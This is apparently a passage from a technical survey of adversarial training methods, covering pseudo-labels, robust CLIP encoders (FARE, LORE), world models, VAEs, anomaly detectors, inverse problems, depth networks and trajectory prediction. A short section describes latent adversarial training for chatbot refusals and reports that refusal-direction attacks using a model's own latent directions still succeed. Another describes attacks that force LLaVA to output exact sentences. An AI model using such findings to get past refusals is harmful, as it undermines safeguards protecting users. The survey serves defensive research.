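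Uesato and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the pseudo-labels by using base classifiers that were wrong on between 7% and 48% of images. Accuracy under attack hardly changed until about 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Even at 48%, accuracy under attack was 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. Ordinary training on pseudo-labels was much more sensitive to errors, losing about 0.78 points of accuracy on unattacked images for each additional point of error. They conclude that the unlabelled images mainly help by making the model smooth, which does not require correct labels.

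### Pseudo-responses for regression

Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, analyses a version for linear regression. A pseudo-response is a predicted number that takes the place of a missing recorded value. The method has two stages:

- Fit a ridge regression with penalty λ to the labelled records, without an attack. Call its weights ŵ.
- For each unlabelled input x, generate the pseudo-response xᵀŵ plus artificial random noise, then run standard adversarial training on the unlabelled inputs with these pseudo-responses as targets.

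Xing assumes independent, normally distributed features, a known noise level, a Euclidean budget and an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs. Under these assumptions, the second stage has a simple solution:

w = ŵ / (1 + α)

Adversarial training shrinks all the weights by the same factor α, which depends on the budget, the noise and the length of ŵ. So if the first fit gives house size twice as much weight as it should relative to age, the robust model does too.

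Suppose ŵ has length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the budget is 0.3. Solving Xing's equation gives α ≈ 0.37, which shrinks every weight to 73% of its original value. The artificial noise causes all of this shrinkage. Without it, the pseudo-responses would be exactly xᵀŵ, and the best solution would be ŵ itself for any budget below about 0.8. The method includes the noise because Xing measures success by the error under attack against noisy recorded values, and a flatter model does better on that measure.

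In simulations with 100 labelled records and a budget of 0.3, the two-stage method had a lower error under attack than ordinary regression. It also beat adversarial training on the labelled records alone when there were many features relative to the number of records.

The most accurate first fit did not always give the best pseudo-responses. With 50 labelled records and 200 features, a ridge penalty near zero gave the lowest error on ordinary inputs, but the best penalty for the two-stage method was about 1 with a budget of 0.3 and about 3 with a budget of 0.5. Xing attributes this to the size of the weights, which also affects the error under attack and so changes the best balance between bias and variance. Choosing the first model by its accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore leave the final model less robust.

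### Keeping an image encoder's features in place

A consistency target can also be an embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces for an input. CLIP is a widely used pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that give an image and a matching caption similar embeddings. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo answer questions about images by passing CLIP's image embeddings to a language model, so an attack that changes the embedding can change the answer.

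Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, propose a method called FARE, which adjusts the image encoder φ to minimise

max over x′ within ε of x of ‖ φ(x′) − φ₀(x) ‖²

Here φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder. The loss is a squared error between two lists of numbers, as in regression, with no class labels. Because the attacker may also leave the image unchanged, a small loss means that ordinary images also keep nearly the same embeddings. The new encoder can therefore replace the old one without retraining the language model.

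Schlarmann and colleagues also bound the change in cosine similarity, which CLIP uses to match images with text. If an image embedding has length L and moves by a distance m, its similarity to any text changes by at most 2m/L. For example, if the length is 10 and the embedding moves by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

The FARE paper compares its method with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains the same encoder on the class labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. TeCoA protects similarities to the names of ImageNet's classes, but it can distort the embeddings of other things. Its loss also does not depend on the length of an embedding, which vision-language models use. FARE uses the same photographs without their labels, with ten PGD steps. Two passes through the data took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

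The table gives results under attack for encoders trained with a budget of 4/255. The LLaVA and OpenFlamingo rows average captioning scores and question-answering accuracy, so they are useful only for comparing encoders.

| Test | Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, four tasks | 2/255 | 2.25 | 33.1 | 36.2 |
| LLaVA, four tasks | 4/255 | 1.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, four tasks | 4/255 | 0.4 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
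| Classification, 13 other data sets (%) | 2/255 | 0.0 | 42.3 | 45.9 |
| Classification, 13 other data sets (%) | 4/255 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Classification, ImageNet (%) | 4/255 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 33.3 |

TeCoA was clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels it had used, while FARE was slightly better on the other tests. FARE's advantage depends on the training budget. When both methods were trained with a budget of 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA averaged 27.0% on the 13 other data sets and FARE averaged 20.5%.

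FARE did better at stopping attacks that try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. These attacks succeeded on all 150 combinations of sentence and image with the original encoder, but on none with FARE trained and attacked at 4/255. Preventing an exact sentence is easier than preserving a correct answer, which explains why the captioning and question-answering scores still fell so far under attack.

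### Later versions of FARE

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE training can be unstable in its early stages and that large budgets, such as 8/255, cost a lot of accuracy on ordinary images. Their method keeps FARE's loss but limits how far the embedding of each unaltered image may move:

‖ φ(x) − φ₀(x) ‖² ≤ ρ · ‖ φ₀(x) ‖²

A small extra network sets a penalty weight for each image. Training raises the weight when the embedding has moved too far and lowers it when the embedding is within the limit. In the paper's experiments, this balanced ordinary and robust accuracy better than using a single weight for all images.

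Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that the limit keeps the cosine similarity to any text within 2√ρ of its original value. For ρ = 0.1, one of the values they used, the bound is 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. A change that large could easily alter which caption fits best, so the support for the method comes from the experiments rather than this guarantee.

*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) applies FARE to world models, which predict what will happen when a robot acts. An encoder turns a camera image into a latent state, and a predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. As with falsified traffic readings, the attack changes the image but not the robot's surroundings, so the latent state of the original image remains the right target.

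In one test, Rathbun and colleagues used attacks designed to make the encoder mistake the robot's current state for another one. They measured the squared distance between the attacked and correct latent states, as a fraction of the squared distance between the correct state and the one the attacker wanted. FARE training reduced this fraction from 0.79 to 0.00 for Dino WM in a simple navigation task, but only from 0.81 to 0.36 for Cosmos 3, a large model trained on real robot data.

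Before FARE training, the attacks also made a third model, r2Dreamer, rank a plan suited to the wrong state above the correct plan in 90%, 63% and 77% of cases in three simulated tasks. After training, these shares fell to 15%, 13% and 7%.

Training only the predictor on attacked data gave little or no protection. Rathbun and colleagues prove that it cannot fully work, because if the encoder maps two different situations to the same latent state, the predictor must make the same prediction for both, even when the correct predictions differ. They also found that FARE had to train on images from the robot's own task, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues protected many tasks by training on ImageNet alone.

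### Language models

Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so an attacker cannot change it by an arbitrarily small amount. Gradients also cannot pass through the step that splits text into tokens. Researchers therefore apply small changes to the token embeddings, or to the hidden states that later layers compute from them.

Jiang and colleagues altered token embeddings during training to stop language models from overfitting when learning a new task from little data. They limited each change to 0.00001 and aimed for better accuracy rather than security. A second consistency target kept the model's output on unaltered text close to that of an average of its earlier versions. On a regression task, scoring how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human scores rose from 89.2 to 90.0 on a scale up to 100.

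*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) alters hidden states in models of up to 7 billion parameters and compares this with altering token embeddings. Changing hidden states can affect the concepts a model uses more directly, so this training may protect against failures even when nobody has found a text that triggers them.

When the aim is to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests, its own undisturbed output is not always a suitable target, because the chatbot may already comply with some of them. An objective can instead combine a preferred response, such as a refusal, with the original model's output on harmless requests:

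−log p( preferred response | harmful request, altered hidden state ) + λ · KL( original output ‖ new output ) on harmless requests

The first term makes the preferred response more likely even under the worst change to the hidden state. The second discourages the model from refusing everything.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) studied the effect of latent adversarial training on Llama 2 7B, an older open model whose refusals depend mainly on a single direction in its latent space. The trained model refused more reliably when an attacker used a direction taken from another model. But it was more vulnerable than models with conventional safety training or embedding-space adversarial training when an attacker had access to it and used a direction taken from the model itself.

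### Copied errors and constant outputs

A consistency target is only as accurate as the model that produces it. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, but a model values it at $350,000. If an attack raises the valuation to $400,000, the penalty pulls it back towards $350,000, which reduces the error. But if an attack lowers the valuation to $310,000, the penalty still pulls it towards $350,000, which increases the error.

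For a labelled house, the task loss gradually moves the valuation towards $300,000, and an online target moves with it. For an unlabelled house, nothing corrects the target directly. Uesato and colleagues found a tolerance for wrong pseudo-labels that may not carry over to regression. An image classifier can tolerate scattered errors as long as the right class remains the most likely one, but a valuation model trained on pseudo-responses that are 10% too high will produce valuations about 10% too high.

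A model can also reduce the penalty on change to zero without being accurate, for example by giving every house the same value or by ignoring the history when it predicts a path. Rathbun and colleagues exclude such models by also requiring accuracy. They prove that a world model predicts correctly under every allowed attack if and only if it predicts correctly on ordinary inputs and no allowed attack changes its predictions.

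The task loss normally prevents a constant output, but a large λ can outweigh it. In the linear example, raising λ from 1 to 100 lowers the slope from 0.97 to 0.25, and the slope approaches zero as λ grows further. The risk is greatest when labelled data are scarce, because the task loss then only weakly constrains the output on most inputs.

FARE has no task loss, but a constant encoder would not minimise its objective, because the frozen encoder φ₀ gives different images different embeddings and a constant output cannot be close to all of them. Freezing the target prevents collapse but also preserves the original encoder's mistakes. An online target lets the model correct its mistakes during training, but it needs enough labelled data to keep the outputs from becoming constant.

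## Using reconstruction as the target

The unaltered input can also serve as the target. It contains no model's mistakes, and the trainer always has a copy of it, because the attack started from it. An autoencoder can therefore learn to turn the altered input back into the original:

min over Enc, Dec of the average over x of [ max over δ in S of ‖ Dec(Enc(x + δ)) − x ‖² ]

Enc is the encoder, Dec is the decoder and S is the set of allowed changes. The objective does not require a class label or a recorded outcome. It also specifies what an autoencoder should output under attack, because copying the attacker's change counts as an error.

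A denoising autoencoder has almost the same objective. It also learns to recover the original from an altered input, but its training draws the alteration at random instead of searching for the worst one. This difference matters more as the input gains dimensions. Suppose every input is a multiple of one fixed pattern of 100 pixels, so that all the inputs lie on a line in a 100-dimensional space. An autoencoder with a single latent number can learn to project whatever it receives onto that line, which removes the part of δ perpendicular to the line and keeps the part along it. A random change of length ε then causes an average squared error of ε²/100, but an attacker can point the whole change along the line and cause a squared error of ε².

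When every valid input is a multiple of one pattern, the inputs lie on a line. No autoencoder can reliably undo an attack that moves an input along this line, because the altered input is also a valid multiple of the pattern. Reconstruction works best against changes that make an input look unlike the training data.

### Attacks on the latent code and on the output

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, describe two ways to attack a variational autoencoder (VAE). In a latent attack, the attacker picks a target image xₜ and looks for a change d to the input x that minimises

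KL( q(z | x + d) ‖ q(z | xₜ) ) + λ‖d‖

Here q is the encoder's distribution over latent points z, and λ sets how heavily a large change is penalized. If the two distributions match, the decoder receives the same information as it would from the target image and reconstructs that image. In one example, the reconstruction of a photograph of Hugh Jackman looked like Anna Wintour. An output attack maximizes the target image's probability under the decoder instead of targeting the latent code. Willetts and colleagues considered latent attacks the most effective ones known. They also threaten any later model that uses the latent code instead of the reconstruction.

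### Smoother encoders and disentangled latents

Small changes to the input do the most harm when they move the latent point a long way, or when a small move in the latent space completely changes the decoded picture. Willetts and colleagues trace both problems to encoders that add too little randomness. An autoencoder with such an encoder can work like a lookup table, in which neighbouring latent points decode to unrelated pictures. More randomness makes the encoder's distributions overlap, so neighbouring points have to decode to similar pictures.

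Their defence penalises the total correlation of the latent coordinates:

KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · … )

Here q(z) is the distribution of latent points over the whole data set. The penalty is zero when the coordinates are independent. Other researchers had used it to "disentangle" the latent space, which means giving each coordinate its own meaning, such as the rotation of a shape. Willetts and colleagues found that the penalty also makes attacks harder, though generally not by improving disentanglement.

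The penalty makes reconstructions less accurate. To limit this, the researchers built the Seatbelt-VAE, which has several layers of latent variables and a decoder that uses all of them. They then trained classifiers on the latent codes and attacked the encoders. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack was 15% with a plain VAE, 46% with the penalty and 57% with the Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 16%, 26% and 39%, but without an attack the Seatbelt-VAE was less accurate than the plain VAE (48% against 57%). None of these models was trained on attacked images.

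Extra layers alone do not protect a VAE from adversarial attacks. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) attacks NVAE, a many-layered model that produces high-quality images, by targeting only its higher-level latent variables. The paper questions whether such models are robust.

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, attribute the VAE's weakness to its training objective, which constrains the encoder only at the training inputs and leaves it unconstrained between them. Their method uses PGD to find, near each training image, the image whose latent distribution is farthest from the original's in Wasserstein distance, then trains the encoder to bring the two distributions closer. The decoder still learns only from original images, so the method adds a consistency target in the latent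 space to an ordinary reconstruction loss. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) adds a similar term that uses KL divergence.

*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) introduced a later method that trains without attacks. The decoder generates a picture from a latent point, the encoder encodes that picture, and training pulls the new latent point towards the original one. The table compares this autoencoding VAE (AVAE) with smooth encoders on coloured handwritten digits. For each method, the researchers froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its latent codes and attacked the classifier with PGD.

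| Method | Reconstruction error | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Budget 0.1 (%) | Budget 0.2 (%) | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 1369.2 | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 1372.5 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 1374.9 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4 |
| AVAE | 1371.9 | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5 |

The reconstruction errors differ by less than half a percent, and the plain VAE has the lowest error but offers almost no protection. Reconstruction quality on ordinary images therefore does not predict how an encoder will behave under attack.

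In these experiments, models with more robust encoders produced slightly worse reconstructions. This tradeoff may be avoidable. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) trains on adversarial perturbations and reports gains in both robustness and the quality of generated images. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues claim the same two gains for a robust autoencoder without random sampling.

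### Anomaly detection

A factory with thousands of photographs of good products and few of faulty ones can train an autoencoder on the good ones alone. The autoencoder should reconstruct good products well and faulty ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score, as in the detector for electricity data.

Someone who wants a faulty item to pass inspection therefore wants it to reconstruct well. Someone who wants to stop the production line with false alarms wants good items to reconstruct badly. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, cover both cases with a PGD attack that maximises

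y · ‖ Dec(Enc(x′)) − x′ ‖

where x′ is the altered image, and y is +1 for a normal item and −1 for an anomaly. The comparison is with x′ because a detector in use never sees the original.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct anomalies well when no attacker is involved. Suppose a pump's pressure reading is always twice its flow reading, and the flow is normally between 1 and 2. A linear autoencoder with one latent number learns the line on which pressure is twice flow. A flow of 10 with a pressure of 20 also lies on that line, so the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly and raises no alarm. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reach zero error far from all their training data, and notes that attackers can exploit these regions.

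Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, used adversarial training mainly to stop an autoencoder from reconstructing anomalies so well. An autoencoder that learns only strokes and edges from pictures of the digit 8 can also draw a 1. They reasoned that features which survive an attack would be more specific to the normal class. Their attack moves the latent code as far as possible:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ Enc(x + δ) − Enc(x) ‖²

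The training step then minimises

‖ x − Dec(Enc(x + δ)) ‖² + 0.1 · ‖ Enc(x + δ) − Enc(x) ‖²

The first term is the reconstruction target, which also stops the latent code from becoming constant, and the second is a consistency target.

The accuracy measure was AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal item, for which guessing gives 0.5. With each MNIST digit in turn as the normal class, ARAE averaged 0.975 on unaltered images, level with the best earlier methods, while a denoising autoencoder with the same network averaged 0.959. On brain scans, ARAE reached 0.970 for tumours, compared with 0.956 for the better of two earlier methods. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.717, slightly below both earlier methods, and that average excludes five of the ten classes because of scores below 0.6.

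When Salehi and colleagues attacked the reconstruction error directly during training, as in the objective at the start of this section, the MNIST average was only 0.964. They attribute this to the encoder and decoder being nearly inverses, which lets the decoder cancel a shift in the latent code. Attacking the output during training therefore leaves the latent code unstable.

They tested security by attacking only the normal items, with the digit 8 as the normal class. At an attack budget of 0.1, ARAE's AUROC was 0.76, while an undefended competitor's fell to 0.17. Lo and colleagues later attacked both normal and anomalous items at almost the same budget, and ARAE's AUROC averaged 0.133 over all ten digits. Their version of ARAE used a different network, so its two scores are not strictly comparable, but ARAE offered little protection against an attacker who can also disguise anomalies.

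Lo and colleagues' own defence, PrincipaLS, combines adversarial training with a severe limit on the latent code. The encoder produces a long list of numbers for each position in a small grid. PrincipaLS replaces each list with a multiple of one learned list, then describes the resulting map of multiples as a mixture of eight learned maps, which leaves an attacker only eight numbers per image to influence. The reconstruction of a faulty item loses most of the item's unusual features and looks normal, so the error is high. A path predictor would need more information than this, but an anomaly detector only has to reconstruct normal items.

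The table gives the average AUROC of a basic autoencoder. MVTec-AD contains photographs of industrial products and materials, and ShanghaiTech contains surveillance video.

| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 |
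| MVTec-AD | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.243 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.223 |

PrincipaLS had the best score under this attack on all five data sets. On the last three, though, the defended detector usually ranked an attacked anomaly as more normal than an attacked normal item. Its AUROC on industrial photographs was 0.243, which is too low for use in a factory.

Adversarial training probably achieves so little here because the training data contain only normal items, so the model can be trained against attacks that raise the reconstruction error but not against attacks that hide a fault. More recent detectors create artificial faults, for example by cutting out part of a picture and pasting it elsewhere. *PatchGuard* (2025) trains on such pseudo-anomalies with ten-step attacks and tests with 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255. It reports a 68.5% improvement in robust detection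 on MVTec. Normal items and artificial faults form two classes, so part of this progress comes from bringing back the class label.

Some detectors of AI-generated images pass an image through an autoencoder and call it generated if the reconstruction is close, so an attacker tries to increase the reconstruction error instead of reducing it. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, made generated images pass as real with changes too small to see. The altered images also fooled other detectors that rely on reconstruction error.

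### Recovering an image from a measurement

A scanner or camera records y = Ax + noise, where x is the clean image and A describes how the device blurs it or leaves parts out. Working back from y to x is called an inverse problem. When a network f does this, the clean image is the natural target, and adversarial training minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ f(y + δ) − x ‖²

Falsifying a measurement does not change the image that a network should reconstruct from it. *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) applies adversarial training to image reconstruction networks.

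The device largely determines how much damage an attack can do. If A records some detail at a tenth of its true strength, a network has to multiply it by ten to restore it fully. A change of 0.1 in that part of the measurement then becomes a change of 1 in the image. Adversarial training lowers this amplification, but some faint detail is lost as a result.

*Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) studies a cheaper substitute, which is to add random noise to the training inputs. For a linear denoiser, the right amount of noise can do the same job as an attack. Suppose the image has length 1 and the measurement adds random noise of length 0.5, at right angles to the image (random noise nearly is, in high dimensions). The denoiser multiplies the measurement by a gain a. With a budget of 0.2, the worst-case length of its error is

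√( (1 − a)² + 0.25a² ) + 0.2a

The best gain is 0.8 without an attack and about 0.73 with one. If training uses random noise of length w instead of the attack, the best gain is 1/(1.25 + w²), which is also about 0.73 when w is about 0.35. The random noise has to be larger than the attacker's budget to have the same effect because it rarely lines up with the existing error.

The denoising autoencoder that Salehi and colleagues compared with ARAE was at a disadvantage, because its random noise ranged from 0 to 0.1 per pixel, while ARAE trained against changes of up to 0.2. Stronger noise might have closed some of the performance gap.

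Training with random noise can replace training with attacks for a linear denoiser because the denoiser can use the same gain in every direction. The proof in the 2023 paper shows that separate gains are no better, up to a small error term. With a blurring device, the best gains differ between directions. An attacker then concentrates on the direction the network amplifies most, while random noise spreads over all of them, so training with noise may not produce the same network as training with attacks.

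### Depth from a second view

A depth network estimates how far away each point in a photograph is. Measured depths are expensive to collect, so self-supervised training uses a second photograph taken from a slightly different position. If two cameras are 0.5 metres apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, a point at distance Z metres shifts by 350/Z pixels between their pictures, or 35 pixels at 10 metres and 17.5 pixels at 20 metres. Training converts the network's depths into shifts and uses them to rebuild the first picture from the second. It then compares the result with the real first picture, because wrong depths usually put pixels in the wrong places.

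*Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023) uses this agreement between views instead of measured depth, and a 2024 paper, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, continues the work. A physical attack, such as a printed pattern on the back of a car, suits the method because the pattern is as far away as the car, so the true depth does not change. Both cameras see the pattern, so the trainer has to add it to both pictures in the right places. The network then learns by rebuilding the altered picture, and the geometry of the two views keeps the depth correct.

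Wrong depths can still produce good agreement between views. On a blank white wall, many shifts rebuild the picture equally well. If the two views are successive frames from a moving car, another car driving ahead at the same speed barely shifts between them. The best reconstruction comes from treating that car as infinitely far away, which is a dangerous mistake for a driving system. Adversarial training on this target would make the mistake more stable.

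### What a good reconstruction can leave out

When the reconstructed image is the product, as in a scanner, a small reconstruction error is close to what the user wants. But a prediction may depend on a small part of the image. In a photograph of a million pixels, for example, a brake light might cover only 100. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, erasing the light adds at most 0.0001 to the mean squared error. Making every pixel wrong by 0.01, which nobody would notice, also adds 0.0001.

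A predictor that takes the reconstruction as input is safe only if its output changes little in response to what remains of the attack, and undefended networks are often too sensitive to meet this condition.

The protection can vary widely between tasks, as results on faces show. Cemgil and colleagues trained one smooth encoder on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and used its latent codes for 17 yes-or-no questions. With an attack budget of 0.1, accuracy was 86.5% for baldness, 33.0% for glasses, 1.1% for smiling (compared with 85.7% without an attack) and 0.6% for lipstick. Some of the high figures may overstate the encoder's robustness, because few of the people are bald and a classifier that nearly always answers "no" is hard to attack. Some of the failures may also be less serious than they seem. One successful attack on the mustache question visibly drew a beard on the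 face, so the original answer was no longer clearly right.

The encoder was trained without information about which of the 17 questions would matter. Someone who has that information before training can build it into the latent space. Jiao and colleagues do this for vehicle paths by adding labels for direction and speed of travel to an autoencoder.

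## Building labels in a latent space

A path has no class label, but its manoeuvre, such as "turning left", can serve as one, and mistaking the manoeuvre causes the largest errors. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 5 metres per second and covers 15 metres in the next three seconds. If it turns left along an arc with a radius of 8 metres, it ends up about 12.6 metres from where it would be if it had gone straight. A predictor that recognises the turn but misjudges the speed by 10% is wrong by at most 1.5 metres. A defence that keeps the predicted manoeuvre correct therefore avoids the worst errors, even if it doesn't reduce the smaller ones.

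A category also avoids much of the problem of a right answer that changes with the input. If a car in the middle of its lane actually drives a metre further to the right, its recorded path is wrong by up to a metre, but the label "moving forward" is still correct because the car is keeping its lane. The category also restores a yes-or-no test of whether an attack has worked, and it is close to the information a planner needs. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *TAE* that human drivers generally rely on high-level predictions, such as whether another car will change lanes, rather than on its exact future path.

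The same group built such categories into a defence called semi-supervised semantics-guided adversarial training (SSAT). "Semi-supervised" means that only some of the training examples have labels. SSAT adds adversarial training to an adversarial autoencoder, whose latent space can hold categories as well as numbers.

### Shaping a latent space with discriminators

Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, train the network in two alternating phases. In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder learn to reproduce the input. In the regularisation phase, the discriminator trains first, and the encoder then trains against it. The latent points only have to match the chosen distribution when taken together over the whole data set:

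q(z) = ∫ q(z | x) p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs and q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for a single input. The KL penalty of a variational autoencoder requires a formula for the chosen distribution, but a discriminator can be trained with only samples from it. A discriminator therefore makes it easy to impose unusual shapes on the latent space. For example, Makhzani and colleagues arranged the latent points of MNIST digits along a spiral.

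The semi-supervised version of the autoencoder splits the latent space into a category and a remainder. One discriminator compares the category with random draws from the ten digits, and another compares the remainder with random draws from a normal distribution. In a third training phase, the encoder learns to predict the class of the few labelled images. With 100 labelled digits, this autoencoder misclassified 1.90% of the test digits, compared with 25.80% for an ordinary neural network.

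Without labels, the categories can acquire unintended meanings. When Makhzani and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 categories and no labels, it put upright and tilted 1s into separate categories. The discriminator only tests whether the category part looks like a draw from the list of categories, so any way of sorting the images passes if it gives the right proportions.

### Manoeuvre and headway as latent labels

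The trajectory autoencoder (TAE) applies this design to vehicles, and its decoder outputs the vehicle's future path instead of reproducing the input. Jiao and colleagues built it to predict traffic and to generate varied traffic scenes for testing planners, not to resist attacks. SSAT uses the same division of the latent space.

The network begins with LaneGCN's feature extractor, which turns the vehicle's past path, the road map and the movements of nearby vehicles into 128 numbers. The encoder compresses these into ten latent numbers, in three parts:

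- The lateral part has three numbers, one for moving forward, one for turning or changing lanes to the left, and one for doing so to the right. Its target is a categorical distribution, which gives each manoeuvre a fixed probability.
- The longitudinal part is a single number for the time headway, the time between one vehicle passing a point and the next vehicle passing it. Its target is a log-normal distribution.
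- The remainder has six numbers for everything else about the path. Its target is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).

The decoder receives only these ten numbers, so an attack can change the predicted path only by changing some of them.

Jiao and colleagues chose headway because it is a fairly stable sign of how aggressively someone drives, while speed and acceleration change constantly. A car that follows 15 metres behind another at 10 metres per second has a headway of 1.5 seconds. They fitted a log-normal distribution to the headways in Argoverse 1, with a location of 0.0682 and a scale of 0.647. The logarithm of a log-normal variable follows a bell curve, so the variable is always positive and has a long upper tail. The fitted distribution has a median of about 1.07 seconds, with 95% of headways between 0.3 and 3.8 seconds.

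The labels come from the driving records, and many vehicles have no label. A vehicle gets a headway label only if it observably interacts with a vehicle in front. In TAE, a vehicle gets a manoeuvre label only if its intention is clear over five seconds, the length of a whole Argoverse scene. The manoeuvre label therefore depends partly on the recorded future, and is a coarse summary of the recorded path rather than independent ground truth.

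Jiao and colleagues found that TAE's encoder identified the manoeuvre correctly 89.16% of the time. Always answering "forward" would have been right in more than 60% of scenes. The mean squared error for headway was 0.36, compared with about 0.92 for always predicting the average.

### The losses for the path, the labels and the distributions

SSAT computes all its losses on the altered history. In the formulas below, a prime marks a quantity that the network produces under attack.

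The path loss is the smooth-L1 loss ℓ, which keeps the recorded path y as its target:

L_path = Σₜ ℓ( yₜ − ŷ′ₜ )

The latent-label loss compares the labelled parts of the latent space with their values in the unaltered scene, written g:

L_label = −Σₖ g_lat,k · log z′_lat,k + ( g_lon − z′_lon )²

The sum over the three manoeuvres is a cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the encoder assigns to the true manoeuvre. The second term is the squared error of the headway.

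Each part i of the latent space has its own discriminator Dᵢ, a small network that outputs the probability that a latent value is a real sample from the target distribution. With sᵢ as a real sample, the discriminator maximises

L_D = log Dᵢ(sᵢ) + log( 1 − Dᵢ(z′ᵢ) )

while the encoder minimises

L_G = ⅓ · Σᵢ log( 1 − Dᵢ(z′ᵢ) )

The discriminators can correct the overall distribution of the encoder's outputs, but they can't determine the correct output for each vehicle. Suppose that 60% of vehicles should move forward, 20% left and 20% right, but that under attack the encoder classifies 40% as forward, 20% as left and 40% as right. The best possible discriminator then outputs 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6 for "forward" and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, for "right". The encoder can lower L_G by moving vehicles from "right" to "forward" until the proportions match, whichever vehicles it moves. Only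 the latent labels determine which ones should move. The headway discriminator similarly discourages impossible values such as −1 second without determining the right value for a particular car.

Jiao and colleagues used very different learning rates, which scale the size of each training step. On Argoverse, the rate was 0.0005 for the path loss, 0.00001 for the latent labels and 0.000001 for the two discriminator losses. The recorded path therefore probably still has the most influence on training, with the latent labels as a correction.

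### One car through the algorithm

The network trains on unaltered scenes before any adversarial training. The algorithm then goes through the training examples one at a time. The numbers in the following case, including the error threshold and the weight, are invented.

A car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, 15 metres behind another car, and keeps its lane throughout the scene. Its labels are "moving forward" and a headway of 1.5 seconds.

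1. PGD searches for a change to the car's past positions that makes the prediction as wrong as possible. The other vehicles keep their recorded paths. The altered history drifts slightly to the right but stays within one metre of the original.
2. The network predicts a path from the altered history. The encoder gives probabilities of 0.05 for left, 0.35 for forward and 0.60 for right, and a headway of 1.2 seconds. The decoder draws a path that averages 2 metres from the recorded one.
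3. The algorithm compares this error with a threshold, say 1 metre. If the error were smaller, the attack would count as a failure and the algorithm would skip to the next example.
4. The algorithm then checks whether the encoder's most likely manoeuvre is the right one. Here it is "right" instead of "forward", so the latent-label loss gets a heavier weight. The loss is −log 0.35 + (1.5 − 1.2)², or about 1.14, and a weight of 5 raises it to 5.7.
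5. The network updates on the weighted label loss, the path loss and the discriminator losses.

Suppose the next attack on the same car leaves the probability of "forward" at 0.80 and the headway at 1.2 seconds, while the predicted path is still wrong by 1.3 metres. The label loss is now about 0.31 and gets its ordinary weight, so the path loss matters relatively more. Jiao and colleagues intend the model to get the manoeuvre right first and then refine the path. Once the error under attack falls below 1 metre, the algorithm skips the car.

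The method departs from the min-max objective because PGD raises the path error instead of the latent-label loss. Training therefore searches for changes that increase the path error, whether or not they do so by confusing the model about the manoeuvre, and never for the change that causes the most confusion about it.

### Why splitting the latent space might help

Jiao and colleagues argue that the three parts separate an attack into independent patterns. An attack not aimed sideways should leave the lateral part stable and affect only the others. If the lateral part does change, the label corrects the encoder directly, rather than through the decoder and the predicted path. They also expect compression to ten numbers to filter out rapid, jerky changes in the history.

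The losses do not guarantee this separation. Each discriminator receives only its own part of the latent space, so it cannot detect a relationship between parts. One of the six remaining numbers could be low whenever a car turns left and high whenever it turns right, and each part would still match its target distribution. The decoder could then recover the direction from that number, and an attacker could change the predicted direction without changing the labelled part.

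The argument also rests partly on the penalty of Willetts and colleagues, which made attacks harder but generally not by improving disentanglement.

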